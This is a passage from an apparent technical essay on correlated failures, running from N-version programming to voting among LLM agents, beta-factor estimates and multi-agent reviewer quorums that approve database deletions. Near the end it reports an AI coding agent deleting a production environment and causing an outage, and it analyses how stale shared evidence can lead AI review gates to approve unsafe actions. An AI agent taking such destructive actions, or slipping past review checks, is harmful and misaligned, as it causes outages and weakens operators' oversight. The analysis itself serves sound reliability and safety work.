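The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose method B reverses the difficulties in the example, failing on 19% of the easy inputs and 1% of the hard ones. The probability that both versions fail on the same input is then 0.0019, lower than if they failed independently. If B instead has the same failure rates as method A on both kinds of input, the probability returns to 0.0181. Using a different programming language or team therefore helps only if it changes which inputs cause failures.

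Estimating θ takes many versions of the same program, which few projects have. For this reason, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the Eckhardt–Lee model as essentially conceptual. The model explains why failures are dependent, but it is hard to use for calculating how dependent they are in a particular system.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

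The critics argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams wrote flight-control software, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure joint failures, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the versions could differ very little.

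The critics also objected to the use of classroom programmers and an acceptance test with only 200 cases. But the programs' average failure rate, 0.07%, was far lower than in a UCLA study that reported its rate. NASA then led a study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, with Kelly on the team. That study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is the best answer to the complaint about method, because the critics had recommended that kind of process. The average version in the NASA study failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%, so voting still helped a great deal.

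Joseph objected on different grounds, arguing that a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no output when one is needed has also failed. That is clearly true of flight controls, but Joseph's distinction still matters for agents, which can often refer a disagreement to a person.

Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem. They advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but did not say it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and came to a similar view. Diversity brings some gain over a single version, but researchers disagree about how much, and the gain in any one system is hard to assess.

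### Coding agents as the programmers

N-version programming was rare because extra versions were expensive, but coding agents have made them cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They combined five agent tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models, and asked for a version from each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program.

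On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. When Ron and colleagues analyzed the Python, Rust and Pascal programs separately, they found 419 joint failures in each language, so changing the language did not remove the overlap.

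The most common fault was in computing the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 encloses them. If the specified radius is 8, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

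Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too strong for this fault, since the requirement to check whether points fit inside a circle is difficult but not ambiguous. Their explanation is more convincing for a second fault, in which some programs compared an angle with a threshold and others compared the complementary angle. These comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the supplied comparison function, a problem similar to the one with cosines in 1986.

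Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The worst program accounts for more than half of the 387, and two better programs can usually outvote it. Without that program, the average is about 173, so voting's advantage over a typical program is much smaller than the drop from 387 to 131.

The published totals match a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is 18/48 = 0.375 on those inputs. A random group of three then has a 31% chance of failing on any one of them, which accounts for nearly all of the 131 failures. Groups of five would still average about 111 failures.

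Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

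| Three versions drawn from | Share of the expected gain |
|---|---|
| One model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| One language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| One prompt style | 41% |
| Different prompt styles | 44% |

Overall, the proportion of fully correct results rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. The best pair of models reached 97%, but the stronger model in that pair reached 98% alone. The independence baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall from that baseline comes from the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The study also left out the largest models.

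Nogueira and colleagues then examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's values were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests may still share a root cause.

### Separate specifications

In both experiments with language models, every version of a program was written from the same problem statement. For an agent, the task prompt is the specification, and asking the model to reason step by step or be creative doesn't change what the prompt requires. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the shared specification of causing common mistakes, but that there is no known published study measuring how much it contributes.

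Knight and Leveson describe two earlier attempts to use separate specifications. In one, researchers wrote two specifications independently and checked them against each other mathematically, which let them find and repair errors before programming began. In the other, Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three, so the same misunderstanding of the task could have entered each of them. Single programs in that study failed on 27% of 100 inputs, and groups of three failed on 20%. The inputs may have been unusually difficult, so these rates are not comparable with the 1986 rates.

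A different author would have to write the second task prompt from the original need, as with the second calibration procedure for the relief valves. Someone would also have to check that both prompts describe the same task, or the agents will disagree because their tasks differ.

Two programmers working from the same specification can still read an ambiguous sentence differently, and their disagreement can expose a mistake. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite-catalogue program that lacked this protection. Its two checking procedures imported the same table of constants, so both applied the same meaning to each status code. The developer had guessed those meanings from the data, and found the errors only after going back to the catalogue's page of definitions.

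## Three models reading hazard statements from one page

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes the hazard statements that apply to chemical substances. Each statement has a code, such as H225 for "highly flammable liquid and vapour". If an agent looking up these codes misses one, a label or safety sheet may lack a warning. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether a vote among three models would reduce such mistakes, and adapted the beta factor to calculate how often the vote would fail.

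### Ninety votes on nine substances

In the full system, one agent finds the substance's ECHA page, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns the codes. The researchers tested only the third stage. They saved the pages of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and had three models read each page ten times. The models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind companies run on their own computers. A program then kept every code that at least two of the three models had reported. An answer counted as correct only if its codes matched the ECHA record exactly.

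| | Failures, one statement | Upper estimate | Failures, several statements | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0.0764 | 0 of 70 | 0.0260 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 0.1150 | 7 of 69 | 0.1291 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 0.1370 | 30 of 70 | 0.4369 |
| Vote | 0 of 20 | | 1 of 70 | |

Gemini has fewer runs because three of its calls never got a reply from the server. All seven of its failures were on one substance, and each time it returned no codes. Qwen failed on all ten runs for each of three substances, leaving out one code each time. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures, leaving one mistake, while GPT-5-mini on its own made none. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare a vote with the best single agent, since that is the agent they would use without voting.

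The upper estimates are failure probabilities from a Bayesian calculation, which starts from prior assumptions and adjusts them to the test results. The researchers repeated it under 32 sets of assumptions, and the table gives the highest result. No model failed on the substances with one statement, but their estimates are well above zero because the prior assumptions still affect them considerably after only 20 runs. A model's failures on the other substances also raise these estimates.

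### Calculating the vote's failures

Let θ_min be the failure probability of the strongest agent, and γ the fraction of it that comes from a cause which fails all three agents at once. (This γ is not the gamma of the multiple Greek letter model.) The probability of a shared failure is

θ_c = γ × θ_min

Each agent also has failures of its own. If an agent's total failure probability is θ_a, the probability that it fails on a task without a shared failure is

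r_a = (θ_a − θ_c) / (1 − θ_c)

The model treats these remaining failures as independent. At least two of the three agents then fail with probability

R = r₁r₂ + r₁r₃ + r₂r₃ − 2r₁r₂r₃

The last term corrects for triple failures, which the three pairs count three times. Putting the shared and independent parts together gives the probability that the agents defeat the vote:

Φ = θ_c + (1 − θ_c) × R

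The program that counts the votes can fail too. If it does so with probability θ_V, the whole system fails with probability

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V) × Φ

As an example, take the upper estimates for substances with several statements, γ = 0.5 and a voter that fails on 5% of tasks.

- The shared part is 0.5 × 0.0260 = 0.0130.
- The remaining failure probabilities are 0.0132 for GPT-5-mini, 0.1176 for Gemini and 0.4295 for Qwen.
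- At least two of these remaining failures coincide with probability 0.0564.
- The agents therefore defeat the vote with probability 0.0130 + 0.987 × 0.0564 = 0.0687.

The same steps give 0.0524 for substances with one statement. Tunctürk and colleagues assume these make up 20% of the tasks, so the average is 0.2 × 0.0524 + 0.8 × 0.0687 = 0.0654. Adding the voter gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0654 = 0.1121, the value in their table.

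### Why gamma makes so little difference

With a perfect voter, raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the upper estimate for the system only from 0.0611 to 0.0714. The increase is small because of the inputs, so it doesn't show that shared causes hardly matter for agents.

A cause that makes all three agents fail can't occur more often than the strongest agent, GPT-5-mini, fails, which is at a rate of 0.0260 for substances with several statements. At γ = 1, the shared cause accounts for all of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 20% of Gemini's and 6% of Qwen's. Most of the vote's risk of failure comes from Gemini and Qwen failing together by chance, and γ barely changes how often that happens.

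| | One statement | Several statements | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.0326 | 0.0682 | 0.0611 |
| γ = 1 | 0.0789 | 0.0695 | 0.0714 |

About 90% of the increase comes from the substances with one statement, on which no model failed. The three upper estimates are closer together for these substances, so the shared part can be a larger fraction of each. The sensitivity to γ therefore depends mainly on the prior assumptions and very little on recorded failures.

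The model also leaves out causes of failure that affect only two of the three agents, although two wrong agents are enough to make the vote fail. For example, no value of γ describes a case where whatever makes Gemini fail on a page also makes Qwen fail. The vote would then fail on at least 12.9% of the substances with several statements, nearly twice the 6.8% in the table.

In the actual runs, Gemini and Qwen never failed together, although about three joint failures (7 × 30 / 70) would be expected if they failed independently. Tunctürk and colleagues call this weak evidence that the agents were more diverse than independent ones, because the failures came in clusters. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three. If Gemini's substance were a random one of the seven, it would fall outside Qwen's three with probability 4/7, so even without any real diversity, the agents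 would more likely than not have no joint failures.

### The voter as a single point of failure

With γ = 0, a voter that fails on 5% of tasks raises the upper estimate of the system's failure rate from 0.0611 to 0.1080, more than four times the increase from varying γ across its full range. The lower estimate rises to 0.0830, slightly above the 0.0822 for Gemini alone. Adding agents doesn't help, because the system's failure rate (θ_sys) can never be less than the voter's (θ_V).

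Five percent is high for a short program that counts codes, and Tunctürk and colleagues assumed 0.1% in their main results. It is more plausible for a language model that merges written answers. But even the simple voting program caused a problem in one run with acetone, when Gemini's call failed, leaving two models. The program still required two votes for each code, so when one model omitted a code, the program dropped it.

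The vote can tolerate one omission when it has three answers but none when it has two, so a two-answer vote is less reliable than the better of the two models alone. Gemini lost 3 of its 90 calls, and Qwen omitted a code on 43% of its runs with several statements. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.4%, or one run in 70. This matches the number of failures, but a single event is weak evidence.

The failure model doesn't include this fallback rule. A developer could change the rule to send a disagreement between two remaining models to a person. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, sending disagreements to a reviewer more generally. They note that the calculation would then need to include the reviewer's own probability of failure.

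### An error on the page would have counted as correct

All three models read the same saved page, and the researchers scored their answers against the record on that page. If ECHA had left out a hazard statement, models that copied the incomplete list would all have been scored as correct. The study therefore measures how well the models read a page, but can't detect errors in the page itself.

The same problem affects the limit on shared failures. GPT-5-mini has a low failure rate partly because the test ruled out errors in its input. If 2% of pages were wrong (an invented figure) and every model copied them, GPT-5-mini's true failure rate would rise by nearly two percentage points. The system's upper estimate at γ = 0 would rise from 0.0611 to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0611 = 0.0799, an increase nearly twice the full effect of γ.

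The two earlier stages could also introduce shared errors. If the first agent opened the page of a similarly named substance, or the second cut off the bottom of the page, all three readers would get the same faulty input. Tunctürk and colleagues say that copying the last agent can't hide an error that every copy receives. Their test excluded such errors by fixing the pages in advance. That makes sense for measuring the readers, but it doesn't show how often the whole system fails.

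The prompt also included an instruction not to use general knowledge of chemistry. Without it, a model might notice that a page on methanol lacks a toxicity warning. The models may have used such knowledge anyway, because the classifications are public and could be in their training data.

The sample is also small, because ten readings of one page are not ten independent tests, particularly when a model fails on all of them. When Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the analysis with each substance counted once, the estimated range for the voting system widened to between 4.8% and 41%. That overlaps with the range for GPT-5-mini, so we can't tell from this evidence which is more reliable. They also chose the values of γ and θ_V themselves and say that future work should estimate both.

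### Estimating a beta factor for agents

One way to estimate beta is to count joint failures in logs. The developer needs tasks whose correct answers come from a source that the agents didn't use. Suppose three agents attempt 1,000 such tasks, with these invented results:

| Agents wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 775 | 180 | 15 | 30 |

The three agents gave 180 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 30 = 300 wrong answers, or 100 per agent. All three were wrong on 30 tasks, which suggests a β of 30/100, or 30%.

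Some of those joint failures could be coincidences. For pumps that fail once in 1,000 starts, an analyst can usually ignore this possibility, but agents fail much more often. Let c be the probability of a shared failure and r the probability that an agent fails on a task without one. The counts must satisfy two equations:

- each agent's failures: c + (1 − c)r = 0.100;
- failures of all three: c + (1 − c)r³ = 0.030.

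Solving gives c ≈ 0.0296 and r ≈ 0.0725, so β is still about 30%, and the expected number of coincidental triple failures is less than one. The model also predicts 14 tasks with exactly two wrong agents, close to the 15 in the table. If the table had shown 60 such tasks, the developer would need a model that includes causes affecting only two agents. With only 30 triple failures, β could plausibly be from 20% to 43%.

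Somebody has to read the 30 tasks to find out what the agents shared, because the counts don't show it. Suppose the answer key was wrong on 5 of them, and on another 12 all the agents had used the same outdated document. Correcting the key leaves 95 failures per agent, 25 of them shared, and lowers β to 26%. The outdated documents are now a known dependency and get their own event in the fault tree. Taking out those 12 failures leaves 83 per agent, 13 of them shared, so β is 16% for the causes the developer hasn't yet identified.

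Another way is to introduce a fault deliberately. The developer picks 200 tasks that all three agents normally get right, changes one relevant number in the document they share, and runs them again. Running the tasks with the original document as well shows which errors the change caused. Here are some more invented results:

| Agents repeating the altered number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
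| Number of tasks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 |

An agent accepted the false number 80% of the time on average. The voting model in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) fits this kind of experiment. In that model, a shared fault raises every agent's error rate, but the agents still err independently. If each agent erred independently 80% of the time, all three would be wrong on 0.8³ = 51% of the tasks. In the invented results, all three were wrong on 70%, so some false numbers must be more convincing than others.

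The experiment measures what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur. The developer could estimate that rate by checking a random sample of documents against their original sources. If 1.5% of real tasks involve a wrong document, wrong documents make all three agents fail on 0.015 × 0.70 = 1.05% of tasks. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, this adds about 0.105 to β. The calculation assumes that agents accept natural errors as readily as planted ones, which is more likely if the developer plants errors copied from the sample.

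### Beta estimated from correlations

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* derives a β for AI reviewers from published measurements, without injecting faults. It calculates a β of about 0.46 from a panel of nine models that were worth about two independent votes, using an assumed error rate of 10%. It compares this with a range of 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics, cited from IEC 61508. The paper calls the transfer indicative and its estimate of shared failures an upper limit, since the correlation could have other causes.

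The panel's own results show how far off the estimate can be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An average model was wrong on about 325, so β can be at most 51/325, or 0.16. The other method, which converts the panel's correlation to a shared failure rate, predicts about 158 items that every model gets wrong at the panel's actual error rate.

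Even 0.16 may overstate the effect of a common cause, because some of the 51 items may have been hard or open to interpretation. But Kohli also found that the models shared a bias toward seeing contradictions where the annotators didn't, which accounted for half of the mistakes on the items that all nine got wrong.

Correlations between pairs of agents don't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose two agents are each wrong half the time, independently, and a third is wrong whenever the first two are both right or both wrong. Every pair is independent, yet all three are wrong on a quarter of tasks, twice as often as if the three were fully independent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a less artificial example, in which each agent fails on 5.5% of tasks and the correlation between agents' failures is 0.12. If the correlation comes from a cause that fails every agent at once,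 a vote among very many agents still fails on 0.7% of tasks. With other patterns of shared difficulty, the vote's failure rate can be as high as 3.1% for the same individual failure rate and correlation.

### The other beta and its correction

Chen also uses the letter β, but for the probability that every model in a pool is wrong on the same question. In the invented log, Chen's β is 30/1,000, or 3%, while the beta factor is 30%. Multiplying an agent's failure probability by its beta factor gives roughly Chen's β if few joint failures are coincidences.

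A rule that picks one of the models' answers can't have an accuracy above 1 − β. The ECHA vote doesn't have this limit, because it builds its list code by code. If each of three models leaves out a different code, all three answers are wrong, but every code still gets two votes and the final list is correct.

The observed β on mathematics was 0.052, compared with 0.023 predicted from pairs of models. In June 2026, Chen interpreted this gap as a sign of a common failure that pairwise statistics miss.

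According to a September update on the project's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), an audit found that evaluation errors caused all 17 failures shared by every model. In 16 cases the grading was defective; some reference answers, such as "x=5" and "864 inches²", were in a form that no response could match. The other case involved a truncated answer. The corrected β is 0 of 330, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1%. With the corrections, the best single model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 98.8%.

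The audit also removed the evidence of shared failure from two other tests. Chen had reported five programming problems that no model could solve, but none remained once the grading allowed for problems with several correct outputs. On science questions without answer options, the number that no model answered correctly fell from 10 of 79 to 0 of 54 after questions that made no sense without their options were removed. *CO · FAILURE* now concludes that blind spots shared by every model are rare, and that the difficulty in combining models is knowing which one to trust on a given question. The audit doesn't affect the mathematical argument that pairwise correlations can't determine β.

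Something similar may have happened with medical questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 107 questions that twelve models had all missed. It flagged 65 of the keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another answer, but none of the keys for 60 questions that all twelve had answered correctly. A reviewing model with the same misconceptions as the other twelve would produce the same pattern. On 94 of the missed questions, at least eight models had agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and on 45 of those the reviewing model chose that answer too. The researchers have released the flagged questions so that clinicians can check them.

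## Reviewers who approve a deletion from one stale metric

The models in the ECHA study voted on the codes listed on a page. Companies also have agents vote on actions such as deleting a server, where a wrong majority can do irreversible damage. A second opinion before a deletion seems sensible. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated the environment of a cost-reporting system, causing a 13-hour interruption in parts of mainland China. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI, but also introduced mandatory peer review.

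Peer review protects less if all the reviewers rely on the same data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu) proposes a way to count how many faults it takes to mislead enough reviewers.

### Three queries that the feed misses

A read replica is a copy of a database that answers queries to reduce the load on the main database. In one of He and Yu's test tasks, someone proposes deleting a replica called orders-read-replica-01. The safety rule allows this only if the replica has no active queries and is less than five seconds behind the main database. The replica is one second behind but has three active queries, so deleting it is unsafe. But the monitoring feed still shows an old reading of zero queries.

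If two of three reviewers have to approve, the old reading leads to a deletion as follows:

1. The feed's reading of zero goes into an evidence file.
2. Each reviewer receives the file, the proposal and the same instructions, but not the true state of the replica or the other reviewers' votes.
3. Each reviewer compares the reading with the rule and approves.
4. The program that counts the votes finds at least two approvals and allows the deletion.

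Every reviewer applied the rule correctly, so checking their reasoning would reveal no mistake. Two other sources in the task would reveal the problem, a network log of connected clients and the database engine's list of running transactions. If each reviewer has a different source, the two with accurate information can outvote the one with the old reading.

In a statement responding to press reports in March 2026, Amazon confirmed an outage in which an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer took the action, and no group of agents voted on it. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. A second AI tool that read the same wiki might well have given the same advice.

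### Counting the faults

The structural cut is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. To find it, an analyst lists the possible faults and notes which reviewers depend on each one. The list also includes one private fault for each reviewer, meaning a mistake that affects nobody else. If D(c) is the set of reviewers that fault c reaches, and an action needs m approvals, the cut is

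κ = the smallest number of faults c whose sets D(c) together contain at least m reviewers

Suppose a deletion needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five read the same feed. One stale reading can mislead all three, so κ = 1, the same as for a single reviewer. If only two reviewers read the feed, a second fault has to mislead a third reviewer, so κ = 2.

The number of faults needed for a wrong approval depends on how far back the analyst traces the evidence. Suppose two reviewers must both approve a deletion, and each gets data through its own API, an interface through which programs request data from a service. If both APIs draw on one database, a single wrong entry there reaches both reviewers. Two faults would seem to be necessary if the analyst traced the evidence only as far as the APIs.

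| Approvals needed | Shared source | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | None | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | One feed reaches two reviewers | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | One feed reaches three reviewers | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | Two APIs, with no known common source | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | Two APIs that draw on one database | 1 |

Discovering another shared source can lower the cut but never raise it, because every combination of faults that was enough before is still enough.

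Engineers do a similar calculation with fault trees, where a minimal cut set is a combination of basic faults that causes the unwanted outcome only if all of them occur. He and Yu's cut is the size of the smallest such set, where the unwanted outcome is faults reaching enough reviewers for approval. The cut doesn't include the probability of each fault, so a higher cut doesn't always mean a lower risk. Two independent feeds that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong 1% of the time, so one shared feed that is wrong 0.1% of the time is safer despite its lower cut.

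### Why extra voters cannot raise the cut

Adding reviewers doesn't help if the number of approvals needed stays the same. The proof is short:

1. Take the smallest set of faults that reaches m of the original reviewers, and call its size k.
2. Add any number of new reviewers. The original reviewers keep their sources, and m approvals are still enough.
3. The same k faults still reach the same m reviewers, who can still approve the action without the newcomers.
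4. The cut of the larger group is therefore at most k.

Adding a reviewer can also lower the cut. Suppose two of three reviewers have to approve and each has a separate source, so κ = 2. If a fourth reviewer joins and reads the first one's feed, and two approvals are still enough, a single fault in that feed reaches two reviewers and κ falls to 1.

Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals also makes ordinary mistakes more likely to get through. If each reviewer independently approves 10% of unsafe actions and two approvals are enough, three reviewers will let through 2.8% of unsafe actions and five will let through 8.1%.

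Raising the approval threshold can help. If three of five reviewers read the same feed, requiring four approvals raises the cut from 1 to 2. But if all five read it, requiring a unanimous vote still leaves the cut at 1, and the only remedy is to give some of them another source.

### What the cut guarantees

He and Yu prove that at least κ faults must occur before the reviewers approve an unsafe action, provided that three assumptions hold:

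- Approving an unsafe action is always a wrong judgment.
- Every wrong approval results from at least one fault on the analyst's list.
- The analyst has recorded every reviewer that each fault can reach. Recording too many is acceptable.

If the reviewers approve an unsafe action, at least m of them approved it. By the first assumption, all of those approvals are wrong. By the other two, each traces back to a fault that occurred and that the analyst had linked to the reviewer who gave the approval. The faults that occurred therefore reach at least m reviewers, so by the definition of κ there were at least κ of them.

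Each assumption can fail. Reviewers told only to check that the paperwork is complete can correctly approve an unsafe action. A misconception that all the models share, but that isn't on the list, can produce several wrong approvals. The third assumption fails if the network tool silently falls back on the monitoring feed during an outage and nobody has recorded this.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes after the vote. A replica can be idle during the review and busy a minute later, when the deletion runs. A fault that reaches a reviewer also doesn't always mislead it, so an unsafe approval may require more faults than the cut indicates.

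### A simulation with programmed reviewers

He and Yu simulated unsafe proposals in which one fault had corrupted some of the evidence. The table shows how often the reviewers approved these proposals.

| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
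| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Each reviewer was a random draw with a preset chance of error, not a language model, and the "three models" were only labels. The results therefore check the arithmetic but provide no evidence about how real models behave.

For a stale reading, the simulation gives each exposed reviewer a 94% chance of approving wrongly. The probability that at least two of three do so is

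3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³ = 0.1590 + 0.8306 = 0.9896

A vote is therefore wrong 98.96% of the time, compared with 94% for a single reviewer. If p is a reviewer's chance of error, adding the vote changes the failure rate by

3p²(1 − p) + p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Voting lowers the failure rate when p is below one half and raises it when p is between one half and one, because a majority vote amplifies whichever judgment is more likely. A convincing false reading makes the wrong judgment the more likely one. With five exposed reviewers and three approvals needed, the failure rate reaches 99.8%.

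Other kinds of fault had lower preset error rates. The formula gives an average of 97.0% for the four kinds in the table, so the small difference between one model and three is due to chance.

With separate evidence, the fault reaches only one reviewer, so the majority is wrong only if at least one of the other two makes its own mistake. An error rate of about 4% for reviewers with sound evidence would roughly explain the result. At that rate, at least one of the two errs 7.8% of the time. If the exposed reviewer errs about 90% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 7% of proposals.

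The table overstates the benefit of separate evidence because it covers only cases with exactly one fault, and three sources have more chances of a fault than one. If each source is independently wrong for 1% of unsafe proposals, evidence faults lead to unsafe approval of about 0.97% of these proposals when the reviewers share a source and about 0.22% when each has its own. Sharing a source therefore leads to about four times as many of these approvals, rather than the 14.5 times implied by the table.

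Real models might question a reading of zero, or they might accept it more readily than the simulated reviewers did. He and Yu published a benchmark so that others can test this. Its 120 tasks, 80 unsafe and 40 safe, cover deletions, security rules, software rollbacks, access requests and compliance with written policies. Each task comes with three evidence files, and on unsafe tasks a fault corrupts the first. The other two each contain enough information for a correct decision, which is more than many reviewers have.

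No results for the 120 tasks seem to be available yet. Kraishan's experiments with faulty tools suggest that agents would often accept the false reading because it is in the expected format. The experiments don't show how often a group would approve the deletion.

### Different models or different evidence

Three models that receive only a file with a reading of zero can't learn about the three active queries, however different the models are. If the file includes the time of the reading, a careful model may notice that the reading is old and ask for a new one, but it can't know whether any queries are active until the database is checked again.

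Using different models can help with errors of judgment, although the evidence is mixed. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that models' results correlate much more strongly within a family than across families. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), where several models judged the same fixed evidence, a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. A developer therefore has to measure whether two models make different errors instead of inferring it from their names.

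In *Viva La Vida* (2026), agents tried to solve an open mathematical problem. On three of twelve occasions, a Gemini model approved a false proof that a GPT model rejected. However, the GPT model approved nothing, so a reviewer that rejected every proof would have done just as well on those twelve occasions.

New evidence can settle a question when more opinions can't. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a software review in which more than 80 agents agreed that a security flaw existed, but a single test showed that it didn't.

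*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) tested real models on 36 simulated infrastructure incidents. A conventional program, called a gate, allowed an action only if enough independent data sources supported it. One Claude Sonnet model saw all the data. In two groups of five agents, one all Sonnet and the other a mix of Claude and GPT models, each agent saw only part of it.

| Five runs of each incident | One Sonnet | Five Sonnets | Mixed group |
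|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions allowed, gate's assumptions true | 0 of 155 | 0 of 155 | 0 of 155 |
| Needed actions carried out | 43 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Unsafe actions allowed, an assumption false | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Typical time per incident | 6.8 s | 26.4 s | 43.0 s |

While the gate's assumptions held, the single agent was as safe as the groups, so using more agents or more varied ones did not improve safety. The single agent missed two actions, both on the same incident. When an assumption was false, such as when the gate's list of possible faults omitted the real one, the groups got more unsafe actions through overall than the single agent did. This may be because any one of five agents can supply an argument that the gate accepts, but only five incidents tested this. He and Yu wrote the incidents and the correct answers themselves, so the results still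 need to be confirmed on incidents written by someone else.

### Recording where evidence came from

To calculate the cut, a developer has to know which sources each reviewer actually used. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu design a controller that calculates it twice. The controller first chooses reviewers whose planned sources give a high enough cut. After they vote to approve, it uses logs to reconstruct which sources they consulted and recalculates the cut, since a reviewer assigned to the network log may have switched to the monitoring feed. If the logs don't show whether two reviewers shared a source, the controller assumes that they did. If the new cut is too low, it refuses the action and requires new votes from a different arrangement.

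Such a record of where evidence came from is called provenance. In the tests with the gate, each record lists the resource, the time, the version of the system that the instrument observed, and the failure domain, which is a group of instruments that one fault could affect. The instrument also adds a digital signature to show which instrument produced the reading and that nobody has altered it. The signature can't show that the reading is true, because a faulty instrument signs its false readings too.

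The gate counts failure domains instead of agents. In one example, the main copy of a database stops answering queries. If it has crashed, a replica should take over. But if it is still running and only unreachable over part of the network, a takeover would leave two main copies accepting changes, and their contents could diverge.

If five agents recommend a takeover because of the same unanswered query, the gate counts their recommendations as one piece of evidence, and it requires three. It has the system take two more readings without changing anything, one through a separate management connection and one from the service that records which copy is in charge. The gate allows the takeover only if both readings confirm the crash.

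This count is reliable only if the list assigns instruments to the right failure domains. In one test incident that He and Yu ran with programmed agents, the list contained a mistake and the gate allowed an unsafe action. For the replica, the equivalent mistake would be to list two dashboards as separate sources when both display the same feed.

Evidence can also become outdated after an agent has read it correctly. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) creates this situation by giving an agent an altered document and restoring the original immediately after the agent reads it. The agent's context still contains the altered text. One remedy in the study is to add an alert that the document has changed, leaving the agent to reread it.

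An agent may have current information and still not use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the records that agents retrieved included the latest value in 55 test episodes, but the agents acted on it in only 30 of them. A reviewer may therefore vote wrongly even if it receives the correct network log.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found across 656 test cases that agents also act before they have the evidence they need. Its records show when an agent established each fact and where the fact came from, which makes it possible to tell a justified deletion from a lucky one.

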